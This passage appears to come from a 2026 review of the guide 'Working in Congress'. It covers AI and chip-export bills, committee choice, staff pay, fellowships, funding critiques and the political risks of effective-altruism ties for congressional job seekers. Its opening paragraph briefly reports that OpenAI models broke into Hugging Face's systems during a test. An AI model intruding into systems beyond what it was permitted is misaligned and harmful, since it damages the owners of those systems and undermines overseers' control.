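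However, none of the eleven AI bills that got out of committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That same week, ten representatives, led by Don Beyer and including Obernolte and Trahan, asked the House leaders of both parties in a letter for immediate action on AI after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Speaker Mike Johnson then canceled a day of votes, so the House left even earlier for a recess that would last through the November elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

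The guide does tell readers, in an endnote, to check whether a bill has the support of party leaders. In 2026 this advice should have been listed with the three steps, because any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 dies, and its sponsors have to start again.

### Chip controls in the defense bill

The guide's map worked much better for AI chips. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* describes three bills that would tighten controls on what China can buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would require mechanisms to detect smuggling, and the MATCH Act would stop China from getting chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers.

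By mid-July 2026, House Foreign Affairs had advanced versions of all three with bipartisan support. The bills were also set to join the Senate's defense bill through the manager's amendment, a package of changes agreed in advance, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), Cooper and Burke noted that by October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee.

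On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed to be added to the defense bill. The chip bills would bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill as of December 4.

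House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking are the committees that the guide lists for these controls. The episode also adds to the guide's advice about the defense bill by showing that attaching a measure to it does not necessarily bypass the committee with jurisdiction. The chip bills still needed Scott's agreement almost five months after they seemed ready to be included. A staffer for the Banking chair was probably as well placed to influence them as one on Armed Services.

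The Senate Banking Committee's minority staff also had work to do. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, reports that Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member, co-led the Senate version of the bill with Jim Banks, a Republican. In July she used a statutory power to demand information from the administration about its enforcement of chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Both examples fit the guide's view that the minority can achieve more on issues that do not divide the parties.

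Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense bill, as Gold reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The map would not have helped with this, because antitrust law belongs to the Judiciary committees, which the guide lists under AI only for visas and immigration. Powerful committees also work on subjects outside their usual areas. Scott's Senate Banking Committee held a hearing in June on AI's effects on small businesses, consumers and household costs, as its *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing* (2026) describes.

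### Which Members care about AI

A relevant committee has dozens of Members, many with little interest in AI. The guide suggests looking first at which committees a Member sits on. Members usually seek seats on committees that cover subjects they or their constituents care about, and chairs have the most power to act. But newer Members may still be waiting for the seat they want, and party leaders and individual senators can lead on an issue without sitting on the relevant committee.

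Public statements are a weaker sign because staff write so many of them. The author gives more weight to detailed, unscripted remarks, such as an exchange at a hearing. Introducing a bill also takes little effort, so being the main sponsor of a detailed bill is a much stronger sign than being one of many cosponsors of a short one that nobody expects to pass.

Members can also join a caucus, an informal group around a shared interest. Congress has hundreds of them, including one for bourbon and one for cement, so membership is weak evidence that a Member is active on a subject. The co-chairs are more promising, because they often have a staffer assigned to the subject.

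Obernolte does well on most of these tests. He chairs the House Science Committee's Research and Technology Subcommittee and sits on Energy and Commerce, so he has a seat on both committees that received his bill. He is the bill's main sponsor, and it grew out of a long, detailed draft. The quotations in his press release count for little. His appearance on a panel in September with OpenAI's Chris Lehane is a better sign, though what he said there matters more than his attendance. The letter he signed to House leaders may be better still because, although signing a letter is easy, he was pressing a Speaker from his own party in the same week that President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax".

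None of these tests shows whether a Member wants the same policies as the job seeker. Obernolte clearly cares about AI safety, but he also wants a national standard to replace state rules. A staffer in his office who thinks states should be free to set stricter rules would have to help write a law that prevents them from doing so.

The guide's list of AI caucus leaders is out of date. In 2021 the co-chairs were Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich and Representatives Anthony Gonzalez and Jerry McNerney. All but Heinrich had left Congress by early 2023. A job seeker should look up the current co-chairs and ask their offices which staffer covers AI.

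"Working in Congress" does not treat a Member's existing interest in AI as essential. A trusted staffer may persuade a Member who has never thought about AI to take it up, while a Member who already cares about it may lack the power to act on it. Committee power is harder for a staffer to change, so it should probably count for more when choosing between two offices. Both chambers will assign committee seats again when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

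## Judging fit and getting a job

Part 2 of "Working in Congress" starts with fit, because knowing the right committee is of little use to someone who would hate the work or cannot get hired. Staffers succeed by taking the initiative and building coalitions, and the author doubts that anyone can do either while constantly miserable.

Staffers often juggle three or four urgent tasks and cover subjects outside their expertise, so they have to make judgment calls with limited information. The hierarchy is formal, and junior staff have little say. Everyone has to get along with people they disagree with or dislike, and nobody has long-term job security. A person who needs long blocks of quiet work will probably do badly, though "Working in Congress" warns against concluding that they are unfit for policy in general. Jobs at federal agencies offer narrower subjects and steadier hours, and jobs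 at Congress's own research agencies are more like think tank work.

"Working in Congress" says staff work 50 to 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, though this applies mainly to mid-level staff, since interns usually go home on time. 80,000 Hours says weeks of 60 hours or more are common. Neither cites a survey, and there is no sign that the hours have improved.

Median pay for House staff assistants rose from $41,000 in 2021 to $51,315 in 2022, after the House raised office budgets by 21%, according to LegiStorm's *House staffers' median annual salary grew by 21% last year*. The newer medians below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025*, its *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* and its 2024 reports on House committees and senators' offices.

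| Job | Median pay | Year of data | Dollars of |
|---|---|---|---|
| House staff assistant | $61,643 | 2025 | 2026 |
| House legislative correspondent | $62,921 | 2025 | 2026 |
| House legislative assistant | $78,605 | 2024 | 2025 |
| House senior legislative assistant | $91,171 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Senate legislative assistant | $87,076 | 2023 | 2024 |
| House committee counsel | $149,718 | 2025 | 2026 |
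| House committee senior professional staff member | $174,664 | 2025 | 2026 |

A staff assistant who becomes a legislative correspondent gets almost no raise. The large raises come later, and a senior committee staffer earns nearly twice as much as a senior legislative assistant.

### Who is eligible

Congress has looser formal requirements than the rest of the government. Most hiring managers ignore majors and grades, and prior work usually counts for more than degrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* summarizes job ads from late 2014 to February 2025 for 43 job titles, so applicants can see what offices ask for.

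According to the guide, permanent residents can hold most congressional jobs, while nearly all jobs on the federal government's USAJobs site require citizenship. This is probably still true, since the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in House offices and Senate committees, requires only that its 2027 applicants be eligible to work in the United States. But that is Horizon's rule, not Congress's, so a permanent resident should check the citizenship requirements in each job notice.

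Security clearances are a bigger obstacle for permanent residents than the guide suggests. Only citizens can get one, as 80,000 Hours notes. About 600 of more than 3,000 Senate staff had a clearance when the guide appeared, and it gives no figure for the House. But many of the jobs that need one are on the Armed Services, Intelligence and Appropriations committees, which are some of the best places to work on military AI and AI funding.

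### Entry routes

Students usually start as interns. Committee internships are more prestigious than personal office ones but harder to get. Spring and fall internships are less competitive than summer ones. More than half of full-time staff once interned in Congress, but an internship rarely leads directly to a job because interns far outnumber vacancies.

Recent graduates can apply to be staff assistants or, mainly in the House, legislative correspondents. Many of them, including some with master's degrees, intern for one to three months while they apply. The main reason to take these jobs is the chance of promotion to legislative assistant. Promotion from staff assistant takes about two to three years in the House and three to five in the Senate. Senate correspondents do more legislative work, so the slower Senate route provides better training.

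People with several years of relevant experience can skip these ranks. They typically come from think tanks or companies where they worked on the same policy issues, and many have a graduate degree. They still compete with insiders, and offices often prefer candidates they have seen work. More senior jobs almost never go to newcomers, except for a few expert roles on committees.

A congressional fellowship suits technical people with little policy background. Offices pay nothing for fellows, so they compete for them. According to the guide, fellows of TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, received offers from more than seven offices on average. "Working in Congress" predicts that few fellows will change policy during their placement, because they spend much of the year learning and some offices train them badly.

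Crystal Grant, a geneticist who joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office through TechCongress in 2020, had mixed results. She worked on three bills, but Warren introduced none of them. Grant also chose to do oversight work because Warren's party was in the minority. She examined the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's statistical methods, and by her account this led the agency to correct its figures on people of color's risk of dying from COVID.

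In 2021 the author knew of no complete list of fellowships. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) now sorts many of them by career stage and subject.

### The search

According to the guide, congressional jobs attract so many applicants that hiring managers almost never interview someone unless a person they know has flagged the application. Many offices fill vacancies without advertising them. The author therefore tells readers to spend dozens of hours meeting people before they apply.

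Former staffers and others who deal with Congress are the best people to start with because they have more time for basic questions. Current staffers can usually spare only 15 to 30 minutes, and they will judge the job seeker as they would in an interview. Before talking to them, the job seeker should know the Member's committees, bills and district, and should mention any local ties during the conversation. It is normal to email strangers, even a chief of staff, though most will not reply.

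"Working in Congress" advises applying within a day or two of a job notice appearing and asking a contact to flag the application. The writing sample should be one or two pages long and suit the job. For example, an applicant for a press job might write a press release on one of the Member's interests. A part-time job as a barista may help an aspiring staff assistant more than excellent grades, since staff assistants spend much of their time dealing with the public.

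An anonymous staffer's account on the Effective Altruism Forum supports most of this advice. The staffer searched for about 20 hours a week for three months and spent most of that time contacting people. They also checked the House and Senate job bulletins every morning and applied within 24 hours. They found their job, which no bulletin had listed, when they emailed a contact about another opening and learned that the contact's own office was hiring. The first interview was the next day, and the offer came about a week later.

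The writer tailored their applications less than the guide recommends. They changed little except the opening of the cover letter and used a college essay as a writing sample, which they later considered a weakness. They also had advantages that many applicants lack, including a committee internship, a legislative director willing to recommend them, a childhood in the Member's state and parents who supported them financially. Someone without these should expect a longer search. The account also covers only one successful applicant, so it doesn't show how many people did the same things and failed.

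### Taking any office and adding AI later

The guide's main rule for a first job is to get a foot in the door. It says junior applicants should take a job in any office in their party that will hire them, and even mid-level applicants should try for every job they are qualified for. Someone with tax expertise who wants to work on AI can take a tax portfolio, help the colleague who covers AI, and take over AI issues when that colleague leaves.

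Congressional offices often give AI work to generalists. The vast majority of staffers who cover AI also cover other topics, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). In *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, from the news site Transformer, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes staffers who come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no other direction. Staffers can also learn the subject on the job. Hammond's think tank trains mid-career conservatives, and the R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* is a six-week course for current staff, taught from a free-market point of view.

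The plan depends on colleagues leaving, but many newcomers who mean to take on AI work later may themselves leave before they can. The staffers in Kao and Ji's data spent just over two years in Congress on average, about as long as the fastest promotion to legislative assistant takes. In testimony to the House in March, Awan (2026) listed lost expertise among the hidden harms of high turnover.

The plan may also take too long. Someone who starts as a staff assistant in January 2027 would become a legislative assistant in 2029 or 2030 in the House, or between 2030 and 2032 in the Senate. 80,000 Hours similarly estimates that strong performers might go from intern to an influential policy job in two to three years.

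The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects very capable AI sooner than that. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, Congress may have made or missed its most important decisions on AI before a new staff assistant is first promoted. But before this update, even the author who expected such AI researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029. Forecasts that change this much are a poor basis for a career plan that works only if they are right.

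If people expect the key decisions to come within three to five years, 80,000 Hours advises them to focus on AI earlier, for instance through a fellowship or a short master's degree instead of a doctorate. It also recommends congressional staff jobs to them, because promotion is fast and most of the jobs require few credentials. It still thinks some investment in career capital is worthwhile, except for people who are confident that AI with roughly human-level general abilities is fairly likely by 2027.

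The foot-in-the-door rule therefore works best for recent graduates. They are unlikely to get an AI policy job straight away, so they lose little by starting in any office. On most forecasts, Congress will also still be making AI policy in 2030. Someone with technical expertise gives up much more by answering phones for two years. It makes more sense for them to apply for fellowships and AI jobs first, and for anyone who shares the AI Futures Project's view to look outside Congress as well.

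### Openings in the new Congress

Very few jobs in Congress are only about AI. In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced in a press release that he was hiring a paid AI policy fellow for his Washington office, to serve in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin found no other House member who had directly recruited someone for their personal staff to work solely on AI.

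Moran introduced a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and he cosponsors three export control bills. His fellow will get to work on AI full time, but Moran's committees give him little power over it. Ways and Means and Ethics have little to do with the main AI bills, and the China Select Committee cannot send bills to the floor.

Hammond says there is a shortage of technical talent in Congress, "especially on the right". But the Democrats won the November midterms, and the majority party hires most House committee staff. As Irwin pointed out before the election, this means Democrats will choose most of the few AI experts on those committees. According to the guide, vacancies also increase when a new Congress begins, particularly if control changes, so Democratic applicants should have more openings in early 2027. Republicans with technical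 skills will have fewer rivals with the same background, but they may have to compete with experienced committee staffers who have lost their jobs.

Some technical jobs are nonpartisan. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019, according to Transformer. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that a bipartisan bill would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. Earlier attempts to revive the office failed, so jobs there are too uncertain to plan a career around.

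### TechCongress and Horizon

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, ten in personal offices and five with committees. Nine have AI in their portfolios. Another works on export controls and semiconductors for the majority staff of House Foreign Affairs, the committee that advanced the chip bills. TechCongress sends equal numbers of fellows to each party. Fellows train for three weeks in January, then interview with offices in February and March (TechCongress, 2026).

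By December 2025, 35 of 130 TechCongress fellows (27%) had become full-time congressional staffers, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Five of the 14 fellows placed in 2025 did so. One of them, Connor Sandagata, covered AI and science policy for Senator Mike Rounds and then became a policy advisor to Senator Cynthia Lummis, with a portfolio that includes AI and export controls. That took about a year, far less than working up from staff assistant, but the fellowship is very competitive.

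More than 80 Horizon fellows have taken full-time placements since 2022, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. That figure includes placements in federal agencies and think tanks, so it is not directly comparable with TechCongress's. Horizon funds fellows for one or two years, requires no policy experience and offers salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. The lowest salary is about what the median House legislative assistant earns. Applications for 2027 closed on August 30, so anyone who starts looking now will probably have to wait for the 2028 group.

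### Who pays the fellows

Critics object to outside donors paying people who help write laws. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by a billionaire couple with connections to AI companies, was funding more than a dozen Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress, agencies and think tanks. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, summarized the story by describing the funding as an effort to shift policy toward the risk that AI could destroy humanity.

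Tax filings show that Horizon received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's funding profile. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage money for other donors, so the filings do not identify the donors who funded those grants.

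The Horizon Institute for Public Service replies in its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* that host offices supervise fellows and direct their work. It also says it takes no money from governments or corporations, according to fundsforNGOs. Supervision by the office is a good answer to the fear that donors give fellows orders, but donors can still influence which kinds of experts reach Congress. The ban on corporate money also still allows donations from individuals who got rich from technology companies.

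Other critics say technology fellowships too often have links to industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the fellowships are broadly positive, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it could hire experts. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) also wants Congress to rebuild its own expertise. He notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 Members. Until Congress pays for more experts, an office that turns down a fellow may rely more on those lobbyists.

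### The political cost of EA ties

In September 2026 Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its senior officials, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to regulation. A 2024 survey found that 70% of the movement's members leaned left, which makes it easy for Republicans to attack.

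This complicates the guide's advice on contacts and money. The author sends readers to the Washington EA community for introductions and suggests EA Funds, a grantmaker, to fund an unpaid internship. An applicant to a Republican office now has to consider how such a grant, or an old Forum post under their name, would look to the hiring manager. The risk is probably greatest for people who hope to move on to a political job in this administration.

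It is hard to say how many jobs applicants will lose because of their EA ties. Forlini's article describes hostile rhetoric but no rejected applicants, and Horizon's call for 2027 still lists the Department of War among the places that have taken its fellows. Nathaniel Moran, whom Trump endorsed, cosponsors a bill that would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, so some Republican offices are open to concerns about AI safety. Applicants with EA ties take less risk by being ready to explain them plainly than by hiding them, because an office that finds out later has good reason to stop trusting the staffer.
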